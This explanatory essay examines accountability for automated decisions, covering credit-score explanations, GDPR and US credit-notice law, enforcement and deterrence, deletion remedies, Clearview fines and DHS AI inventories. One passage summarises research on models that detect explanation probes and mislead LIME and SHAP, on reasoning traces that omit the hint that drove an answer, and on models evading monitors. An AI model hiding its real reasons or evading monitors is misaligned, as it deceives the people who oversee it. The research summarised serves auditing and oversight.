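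This is a good argument against a finding of dishonesty, the question before the anti-corruption body, but a much weaker account of who should answer for the scheme. The minister relied on the heads of department, who relied on their staff, and a chain of reasonable reliance can end with nobody having checked the law. The same report accepts that ministers are ultimately responsible for a defective proposal even without personal failing. A duty attached to the office would have required Morrison to explain the scheme's legal basis regardless of what he had suspected.

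More people faced disciplinary findings than corruption findings. The Royal Commission's work led to 16 referrals to the Australian Public Service Commission, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but many had already left, and it could not demote or fine those people. After the corruption findings, the Greens, an opposition party, said the scheme's "architects" had "walked away scot-free", according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

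The government has since published the sealed chapter, and the Attorney-General told parliament that all the investigations were over (Canberra Daily, *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*). In July 2026 an employee of Services Australia, as DHS is now called, alleged that she had been mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

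## What counts as an adequate answer about an automated decision?

The Ombudsman who asked about Robodebt received a partly false answer and relied on it in a public report. A duty to answer achieves little if the forum cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. What makes an answer good depends on the question, and a forum may want to know four different things about an automated decision. The table shows what the bank could reply about the courier's refusal once it had found that the missed rent payment was another person's.

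| Question | The bank's reply | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | It combined a payment history with a summary of her statements, gave her 540 and refused her for scoring below 600 | Explanation |
| Why did it produce this result? | The missed payment cost her 100 points, and without it she would have scored 640 | Explanation |
| Was the result right under the rules? | No, because the payment was not hers and the bank must not refuse loans on false records | Justification, which fails |
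| Why use such a system at all? | Evidence that the score predicts default, and an argument for letting it decide alone | Justification |

The bank could explain the courier's score perfectly and still have no defence for refusing her.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, relates the difference between explaining and justifying to an older philosophical distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they support it. A judge might settle on a verdict by instinct but has to support it with law and evidence in the written judgment. In Górski's view, technical work on explainable AI deals with how a system reached its result and leaves out how that result is supported.

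### A score with three factors

The courier still needs a van, so she tries a second lender. Its formula is also invented, and short enough to work through by hand:

score = 300 + 4 × income − 3 × debt ratio + 10 × years at current address

Income is in thousands of euros a year, and the debt ratio is the percentage of income spent on repaying debts. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 400. The courier earns €40,000, spends 45% of it on repaying debts and moved home two years ago. Her score is 300 + 160 − 135 + 20 = 345, which is 55 points short.

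The lender could give her a counterfactual explanation, which tells her what would have changed the result. Each extra €1,000 of income adds four points, so she would have passed with €13,750 more, for an income of €53,750. Each percentage point off her debt ratio adds three points, so a ratio of 26% would have given her a score of 402. She can check both statements with a calculator, and the second gives her a realistic target.

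Neither statement helps settle whether years at an address should count. Someone with the same income and debts who had lived in one place for seven and a half years would have scored exactly 400 and got the loan. Someone who arrived in the country last month gets no points for this factor, however well they managed their money elsewhere, so the factor may disadvantage recent migrants. To justify using it, the lender would need evidence that people who have moved recently default more often than others with the same income and debts. It would also have to argue that the gain in accuracy is worth turning away newcomers who would have repaid.

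A counterfactual can even prevent the question from coming up. The lender chooses which changes to mention, and if it mentions only income and debt, the courier may never learn that her address counted. If it mentions the address, she can do nothing about it except wait, but she has a ground for complaint. In a similar example from Górski, a 55-year-old applicant who learns that the model would have approved him at 50 cannot become younger, but he can use the information in a legal claim.

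### What European law requires

Articles 22 and 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matter most to someone whom a lender has refused through an automated decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, for such decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

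In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender. But the ruling left open how much an agency has to explain.

The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case from Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the actual profile had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

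An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that the company had already met its duty, although it had told her nothing more since. She went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check this information.

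The CJEU held in February 2025 that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation. However complex the calculation, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. A complex formula alone, or a description of every step, is not enough because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The second lender could therefore meet much of its duty by giving the courier the two counterfactuals about income and debt, provided it also told her that it had used her address.

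Companies can no longer refuse to explain an automated decision just by pointing to a trade secret. They must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person affected may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access wherever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

The ruling should produce explanations that are easier to understand than the expert's list, but harder for the recipient to check. With the formula and a year of scores, CK or someone helping her could have tested the company's account. If the company only tells her which changes to her data would have led to a different result, she has to trust it unless an authority or court examines the formula.

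The right also covers only explanation, so a company can meet it by describing the principles it applied without defending them. Górski wants the right to an explanation to include legal justification, because he thinks technical explanations alone create a "regulatory fiction" of transparency. He is right that applicants need both, but keeping the two duties separate seems clearer. If one right covered both, a lender could send a long explanation and treat it as a justification. The right to contest a decision is a better basis for requiring the lender to justify it.

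Borrowers have further rights under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). These rights apply whenever the assessment of a borrower involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The borrower can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. Górski also cites a rule that lenders must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the borrower's financial and economic circumstances. The second lender would have to argue that two years at an address is such a circumstance. However, the directive protects people who borrow for private purposes, so the courier could use it for a loan for a family car but probably not for her work van. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives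 a right to an explanation, but only where other EU law does not already provide one.

### Reasons in American credit notices

The United States has no general right to an explanation, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, but lenders there have had to give reasons for refusals since long before the current AI models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, impose this duty. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sets out the rule in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender that turns down a completed application has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, so the message the courier got from her first bank would break this rule.

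The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, requires the stated reasons to be factors that the lender actually scored. The lender cannot leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

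The commentary accepts several methods for choosing the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, or with the average for all applicants. The table applies both methods to the courier, using invented averages.

| Factor | Courier's points | Average near the cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
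|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 160 | 172 | 12 | 208 | 48 |
| Debt ratio | −135 | −117 | 18 | −108 | 27 |
| Years at address | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |

An applicant's main problem can be her address when she is compared with people near the cut-off, but her income when she is compared with all applicants. Both calculations are correct. A lender that uses three factors can list them all, but one that uses forty has to choose which to report, and its method of choosing may determine whether the applicant learns that her address mattered.

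In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued circulars about AI and the notices lenders must give when they refuse credit. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's position was that a lender could not excuse itself because its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but its withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), did not question their content. Lenders must still give specific reasons, so a lender that cannot work out why its model refused someone cannot write a lawful notice.

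Another change makes it harder to object to a reason after learning it. Under Regulation B's former "effects test", a neutral-looking factor could be unlawful because of its results for a protected group. A new rule eliminated the test from 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). In November the US Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, PYMNTS reports. For now, an American applicant can still learn that "length of residence" counted against her, but she has a weaker basis under Regulation B for demanding that the lender justify that factor's effect on migrants.

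### Are the reported reasons the real ones?

The second lender's explanations are exact because anyone can read its formula. Górski notes that financial institutions often choose methods simple enough for their staff to use. More complex models need separate software that estimates the reasons after the decision. One widely used method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records how the model responds to them, and fits a simple formula to the responses. Another, SHAP, divides the difference between a person's score and the average score among the factors. For the second lender's formula, SHAP would give exactly the shortfalls in the last column of the table. When factors interact, the division depends on further assumptions.

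An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the result. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, showed that an operator can deliberately make an explanation unfaithful. LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on artificial cases, which often do not resemble real people. The researchers built models that could recognise these cases and treat them differently. In a test on a German credit dataset, the model judged real applicants by sex but artificial cases by a harmless factor. The explanations tended to name the harmless factor, and LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

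An operator may be able to change the reasons given for a decision without changing the model. Hwang, Bell and colleagues, in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), found that ordinary choices about recording data, such as grouping ages into bands, can change how important a factor appears. The second lender could do something similar by recording income as two factors, earnings from deliveries and other earnings. If the courier's 48-point shortfall on income split into two shortfalls of 24, her address (30) and debts (27) would become the top two reasons, although no applicant's score had changed.

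*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that each explanation come with information about how stable it is and whether it is connected to the model's prediction. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that challenging a LIME or SHAP explanation only challenges an approximation of the model. The objection is fair for LIME, but not for every explanation given after a decision. An examiner can check a counterfactual on the model itself by changing the debt ratio to 26% and seeing whether the model approves the loan.

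Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which makes the explanations easier to read but not more trustworthy. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, a reader would see reasons for the answer but not the hint that had prompted it.

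Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models without planting hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then swapped the two and asked again. Some models tended to answer yes both times, or no both times, and gave a plausible argument for each answer. This pattern appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same version of Claude did almost perfectly here but badly in the study that planted hints. The two studies tested for different failures, so no single percentage can measure faithfulness.

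Counterfactuals written by a language model can also be unreliable. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had models make a prediction about a case and then alter the case to change the prediction. The alterations usually worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest alteration that would work, the models typically made one too small to change the prediction. A lender that relied on such answers might tell the courier to double her income when a smaller increase would be enough, or to pay off a debt, only for her to be refused again.

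Written reasoning seems more reliable when a model needs it to solve the problem. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models struggled to hide what they were doing on tasks they could not complete without writing out the steps. Labelling a payment as income or a gift is easier than that, so the model that read the courier's statements could easily produce the label first and a reason afterwards. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and rates for newer ones may differ. But a lender can run the same kind of test on its own system, for example by changing the name on a statement and checking whether the label changes while the stated reason stays the same.

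### A fluent answer may not be the operator's answer

If the courier asked her first bank's chatbot about the refusal, it might reply that irregular earnings make repayment less certain. This may neither explain nor justify the refusal, although it sounds as if it does both. The missed rent payment made the difference in her case, but the chatbot may never have had access to the log. The bank may have no figures on whether people with irregular earnings default more often.

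In *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues give an example of a true answer that is still inadequate. A customer at a cash machine types "one hundred" instead of "100". The component that reads the amount can report only that it found a letter where there should be a digit. This is correct but does not help anyone fix the problem, because the component has no information about the customer or the purpose of the request. They argue that whoever gives an account needs control over the process and awareness of the situation. A chatbot on the bank's website usually has neither that control nor that awareness.

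Giving a justification also creates commitments. If the bank defends its penalty for irregular income with evidence about default, it should be ready to produce the evidence, apply the same reasoning to other applicants and drop the penalty if the evidence does not support it. Only people with authority at the bank can make those commitments. They could use a language model to draft the reply if someone checks the draft against the records and the bank accepts it as its own position. Air Canada had to pay compensation for its chatbot's false statement about fares, but its liability did not mean that anyone at the airline had considered and endorsed the statement.

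### What the forum needs

Even an honest answer is of limited use to a forum that cannot assess it. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) distinguish global explanations, which describe how a system works overall, from local ones, which explain a single decision. They argue that the level of detail should depend on the audience. The courier needs a short local explanation that she can check against her own papers. A regulator investigating the address factor needs a global explanation, with results for migrants and non-migrants, because it would learn little from a thousand individual letters.

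Reading either kind takes expertise. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites a warning by Grote and Paulo that interpreting algorithmic explanations correctly requires statistical and specialist knowledge that most people lack. The Vienna court had to appoint an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. An applicant refused a €12,000 loan can rarely afford an expert, so she may need a regulator or a consumer organisation to examine the answer for her.

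Getting an adequate answer also takes time. CK was still waiting for an adequate explanation more than five years after the Austrian court had ruled in her favour. By then, few people would still want the phone contract. A short deadline for the lender, like the 30 days in Regulation B, helps the applicant act while the loan still matters to her. But the forum needs longer than that to test a complicated answer, so the lender has to keep the records until the forum has finished.

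One reply is rarely enough, because people often learn from the first answer what to ask next. Williams and colleagues distinguish information that an organisation provides unprompted from information that people have to seek. A refusal notice is the first kind, and the most useful questions come after it. Once the courier learns that "length of residence" counted against her, she can ask whether she would have passed with seven and a half years at her address. A regulator could then ask how well the formula predicts default without that factor. If the lender has to answer only once, it can ignore both questions.

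Finally, the forum must be able to reject an answer. The city of Vienna accepted Dun & Bradstreet's account even though a court had already found it insufficient, which left CK with a favourable ruling but no explanation. A forum with this power can send back a reply that is vague, contradicts the records or explains a factor without defending it. If the lender still has no adequate answer, a person should decide the application afresh. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) goes further and questions whether organisations should automate a decision at all if they cannot give people enough support to contest it.

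## What makes a duty about AI enforceable?

A forum that rejects a poor answer needs some way to make the lender improve it. If the lender can ignore the forum at no cost, the courier gains nothing from the rejection. A duty is enforceable only if several conditions hold, and one missing condition is enough to defeat it. For the first bank's duty not to refuse loans because of false records, they are, in order:

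1. The duty is definite enough that someone can say when the bank has breached it. "Do not refuse a loan because of another person's debt" passes this test. "Treat customers fairly" invites an argument in almost every case.
2. A regulator or court has jurisdiction, meaning legal power over this company and this kind of conduct.
3. Someone detects the breach. The courier may never hear of the rent payment, and a regulator may never inspect the bank.
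4. Someone can prove it, for example with the bank's log and the data supplier's file.
5. The consequence is large enough to matter to the bank.
6. The bank pays or complies, or an authority can make it do so.

The middle conditions depend on the records and answers described in earlier sections. Novelli and colleagues define the goal of enforcement as deciding what consequences an actor must bear, based on the evidence that reporting and oversight have produced.

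### When does a breach pay?

The economist Gary Becker analysed lawbreaking as a choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), and a simple model of deterrence follows from his approach. A company compares what it gains from a breach with the penalty it can expect. The breach pays when

G > p × F

where G is the gain, F is the penalty, and p is the chance that the company ends up paying it. That chance is itself a product: the chance of detection, times the chance of proof after detection, times the chance of collection after proof.

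Suppose the bank could catch most mismatched rent records by spending €200,000 to check them against a second source. If it skips the checks, it saves that money but risks a €1 million fine. The chances of detection, proof and collection are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, which multiply to p = 0.1, so the expected penalty is €100,000. That is half of what the bank saves, so skipping the checks is profitable even though the fine is five times the saving.

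| Change | p | Expected penalty | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | €100,000 | Yes |
| Better records raise the chance of proof to 0.9 | 0.225 | €225,000 | No |
| Audits make detection certain | 0.2 | €200,000 | It breaks even |
| The fine rises to €2.5 million | 0.1 | €250,000 | No |
| The fine rises to €10 million, but nobody can collect it | 0 | €0 | Yes |

Better records change the result by raising the bank's expected penalty by €125,000, without any increase in the fine. But this also gives the bank a reason to lose them. A duty to keep logs therefore needs its own penalty, with an expected cost above €125,000. This should be easier to arrange than a bigger fine for the original breach, because a missing log is easy to prove.

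The model assumes that the bank chose the breach, but the bank may not have known that its supplier was mixing people up. It leaves out bad publicity, legal fees and the many employees who obey the law without calculating anything. The manager who saves €200,000 this year may also have left by the time a regulator imposes the fine. The chances in the formula are the company's own guesses, so a regulator that is better at catching breaches than companies believe will deter fewer of them than it could. The model also treats the fine as the only consequence, which leaves out the courier, who receives none of the money.

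### Six kinds of consequence

| Consequence | Effect on the company | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | It loses money | It may be unable to pay, out of reach, or rich enough not to care |
| Order to stop | It has to end the practice | It keeps past gains, and someone has to check that it obeys |
| Deletion of a model | It loses what it built through the breach | It keeps past revenue and may be able to rebuild |
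| Loss of market access | It loses future customers | Customers who rely on the product suffer too |
| Contract terms | A business customer can leave or claim damages | Only the parties can normally use them |
| Private lawsuit | It compensates the person harmed | A small claim may cost more than it recovers |

Maximum fines range from $1,500 per violation under New York City's law on hiring software to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover under the EU's AI Act. The amount collected can be far smaller than the amount announced. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, obtained a proposed $18 million judgment against the company Air AI, but agreed to suspend all but $50,000 because the company and its operators could not pay. The order also bans them from selling business opportunities, which may matter more to them than the payment.

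An order to stop lasts only as long as an authority is willing to defend it. In December 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, from offering any service for generating customer reviews. A year later the agency cancelled the ban. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* found that the original complaint did not show a breach of the law and that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation. The legal argument has some merit, since the complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr. But the facts were the same in 2024, when the FTC approved the ban over the votes of a minority that included Andrew Ferguson, who was chairman by the time the agency cancelled it.

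The reversal followed a White House plan directing the agency to review its past orders. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* (2025), a law firm's commentary, counts more reopened FTC orders in 2025 than in any earlier year. In Congress, a bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems that it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

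The threat of losing a market can make a company comply quickly. In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable there. It returned about four weeks later with new privacy information and an age check. The threat is less credible when people cannot go four weeks without the product. If a regulator suspended the courier's scoring company overnight, hundreds of other applicants might have to wait for their loans.

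The parties to a contract write its duties themselves, so they can set terms that regulators can't. The bank could require the scoring company to pay €500 for every mismatched record, which would be definite, easy to prove and simple to deduct from the next invoice. But this works only if the contract includes such a term. The FTC alleged that the dating site OkCupid gave an outside company nearly three million user photos without any contractual restriction on their use. The users had no contract with the outside company.

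Private lawsuits pay the people who were harmed, but the amounts are often too small to justify suing. Jake Moffatt's C$812 from Air Canada would not have covered a lawyer. Combining claims can make a suit worthwhile. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the AI company over books it had copied from pirate libraries, and the company settled for $1.5 billion, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). The courier's case is harder to combine with others, because each applicant would first have to find out that somebody else's debt was in the file. Public authorities can also sue, as California did against OpenAI in November 2026.

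### Deleting the model

A company that only pays a fine keeps the product it built by breaking the law. In 2019 the FTC began ordering companies to delete such products, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a law firm's history of the remedy, quotes Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, who reasoned that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm they developed with it.

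The first order concerned Cambridge Analytica, which had illegally collected data from Facebook users. In January 2021 a settlement gave the photo app company Everalbum 90 days to destroy every model it had developed wholly or partly with illegally obtained data. A year later the company reported that it had done so. Orders against WW (formerly Weight Watchers), the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid followed. The Rite Aid order extended the remedy from improper data collection to improper use. The FTC alleged that the chain's facial recognition had wrongly identified customers as criminals, and that some of these customers were then banned from its shops or reported to the police.

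Deletion has advantages over a fine because an authority does not have to estimate the model's value, and a company with no cash can still comply. But an early critic on LexBlog objected that large companies could absorb the loss and rebuild a model within weeks, and pointed out that Everalbum paid no fine. The objection is weaker for today's largest models, which cost far more to train. It still applies to something like the courier's scoring formula, which the provider could refit in an afternoon with lawful data.

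Deleting everything may also be excessive if only a little of the data was unlawful. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which try to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) explains that, in principle, these methods are more targeted than destroying the model and cheaper than retraining it. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that even perfect unlearning would not cancel liability for copying the data, just as returning stolen property does not undo a theft. They assume that unlicensed training infringes copyright, which others dispute. Their reasoning about timing is useful even without that assumption, because a company that expects only to have to clean up its model if caught has little reason to check its data beforehand. They argue that remedies may also have to take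 away the company's gains.

Deletion can come late, as it did for OkCupid users' photos. Clarifai, a facial-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested, received the photos in 2014. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match in March 2026. The settlement permanently forbids the two companies to misrepresent their privacy practices, but it requires no payment or deletion. The FTC had no power to fine them for a breach of this kind, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

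Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified in April that it had deleted the photos. It also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them, but did not disclose how long it had used those models. After twelve years, deleting a facial-recognition model may do its owner almost no harm.

The FTC now seems reluctant to order deletion. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, note that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either.

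### When the evidence is missing

Proof is often the hardest condition for an injured person to meet, because the company holds the evidence. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, is meant to correct this. It treats software, including AI, as a product. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until the same date to write it into national law, according to Mondaq's *Radical changes to Europe's product liability rules adopted*.

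The directive does not require a claimant to prove fault. But as Chambers' *Defective by design* explains, she must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

Suppose the courier eventually gets her van, and its automatic braking system stops it dead on an empty road and injures her neck. She has a video of the road and a doctor's report, but the sensor data and the software belong to the manufacturer. The directive would help her in stages:

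1. Under Article 9, she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the braking system was defective.
3. If the manufacturer hands over the data but the system is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely.
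4. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

In the deterrence model, these rules raise the chance of proof when the records are poor. Withholding a log no longer protects the manufacturer, since the court will presume that the braking system was defective. But the duty covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so a company that never recorded the sensor data could argue that it has nothing to disclose. The courier would then depend on the third step, or on a separate law that requires the system to keep logs.

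None of this helps with the refused loan, because a missed business opportunity is a purely financial loss. The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for things people use only for work. The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, with common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof where someone's fault led an AI system to cause damage. It might have helped the courier, depending on how national law treats financial loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. The courier can still seek compensation under the GDPR if the bank or another company mishandled her data, but she would have to show that the mishandling caused her loss.

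### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media into a database. Its customers, mostly police forces and other public bodies, can upload a picture of someone and search for matches. European data protection authorities easily detected this because Clearview sells the service openly, but they have had much more trouble making the company pay fines.

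| Country | Fine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million, May 2022 | In dispute before the courts |
| Italy | €20 million, 2022 | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million, 2024 | Imposed on top of an order to stop |

France and Greece also fined Clearview AI €20 million each in 2022. In April 2025, a member of the Italian authority said he was working with US authorities just to notify Clearview of the Italian decision. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reports that Italians' data was still on the company's servers despite an order to delete it. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the Dutch figure.

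The British case has depended on jurisdiction. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also ordered Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' images and delete those it had. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 a tribunal cancelled both decisions because it considered the company's activities outside the scope of data protection law, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. Foreign states are immune from such regulation, and the ICO's lawyer argued that the tribunal had wrongly extended that immunity to a private company that served them.

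ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) announced that the regulator had won on appeal in October 2025. The Upper Tribunal held that UK law covers Clearview's processing of UK residents' data. But it did not decide whether the fine should stand and sent that question back to the lower tribunal, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) explains. In December 2025 Clearview got permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal on jurisdiction. That appeal had not been heard when Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) appeared in March 2026, almost four years after the fine.

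Clearview's fines fit the last row of the deterrence table. If the chance of collection is close to zero, so is the expected penalty, and a fine ten times as large would make no difference. Penalizing someone within regulators' reach might help. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police, who are within its jurisdiction, about €250,000 for using Clearview unlawfully. The Dutch authority has said it is looking into whether it can hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

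A company within a court's reach may still be unable to pay. In March 2025 a US federal judge approved a settlement of privacy claims against Clearview. The company did not have the cash to pay the people affected, so the settlement gave them a claim on 23% of its value. Their compensation therefore depends on how well Clearview's business does.

### A deadline that nobody enforced

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is clearly subject to American law, but its duties on AI show what happens when no independent body acts on a breach. Federal law requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses where practicable. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) added rules for "high-impact" uses, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them and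 offer an appeal. They had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply by 3 April 2026.

The DHS inventory of January 2026 listed 51 active high-impact uses of AI. One was Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration agents had been using since May 2025 to identify people by their faces and fingerprints. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished the app's impact assessment and had no appeal process for people it misidentified.

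DHS had decided that a further 46 uses were not high-impact, although they belonged to categories that OMB presumes are. It usually said that the software only supported a human decision. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy. The phrase "principal basis" makes the defence hard to refute, because an officer can nearly always claim to have considered something else. The department also decides which category applies.

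DHS did not publish a full account of the safeguards by the deadline. An update in July supplied most of the missing information, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes other changes that left the public with less. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had listed. ICE reclassified its licence plate reader as a pilot, which exempts it from most of the rules, although it had been in use since September 2025. DHS may have met the requirements by April and published the evidence late, but outsiders could not tell.

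The inventory has had some value. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in February that the January version contained the required information. DHS has since retired a tool that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond, and reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact. But an agency can complete the form and still disclose very little. Asked in the inventory whether anyone monitors Mobile Fortify for harm to civil rights, DHS answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" and gave no results, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The department's inspector general had also found 66 uses that DHS left out of its public reporting without formal justification.

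Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that DHS has not met even the current administration's minimal standards. By the time they wrote, in October 2026, DHS had also adopted a new internal policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including the ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Waivers must be consistent with the law and with government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), says that a rule with a built-in waiver is not a rule. He objects that no independent office reviews the waivers, that Congress and the public are not notified of them, and that they never expire.

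The deadline was definite, and the inventory revealed many of the gaps, but there was no body outside DHS that would switch a system off. OMB wrote the rule but left each agency to apply it, so DHS was in effect both the actor giving an account and the forum judging it.

### Punishment and candour

Bowman praised one entry in the July inventory, for an ICE translation tool, as "what a good disclosure looks like". He also complained that the entry revealed a year of unreported use in immigration interviews. Both reactions are fair, but an official who reads them may conclude that a vaguer entry would have caused less trouble, a problem that heavier penalties make worse.

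The deterrence model shows why. Suppose the courier's bank discovers that it has refused 160 people because of other people's debts. If it says nothing, its expected penalty is €100,000, as before. If it reports the error, detection is certain and proof nearly certain, so its expected penalty rises to almost €500,000 even if the chance of collection stays at 0.5. Tripling the fine would triple both penalties and widen the gap between them, giving the bank more reason to stay silent. The regulator would then learn less about how such errors happen, and other banks that use the same scoring company would go on making them.

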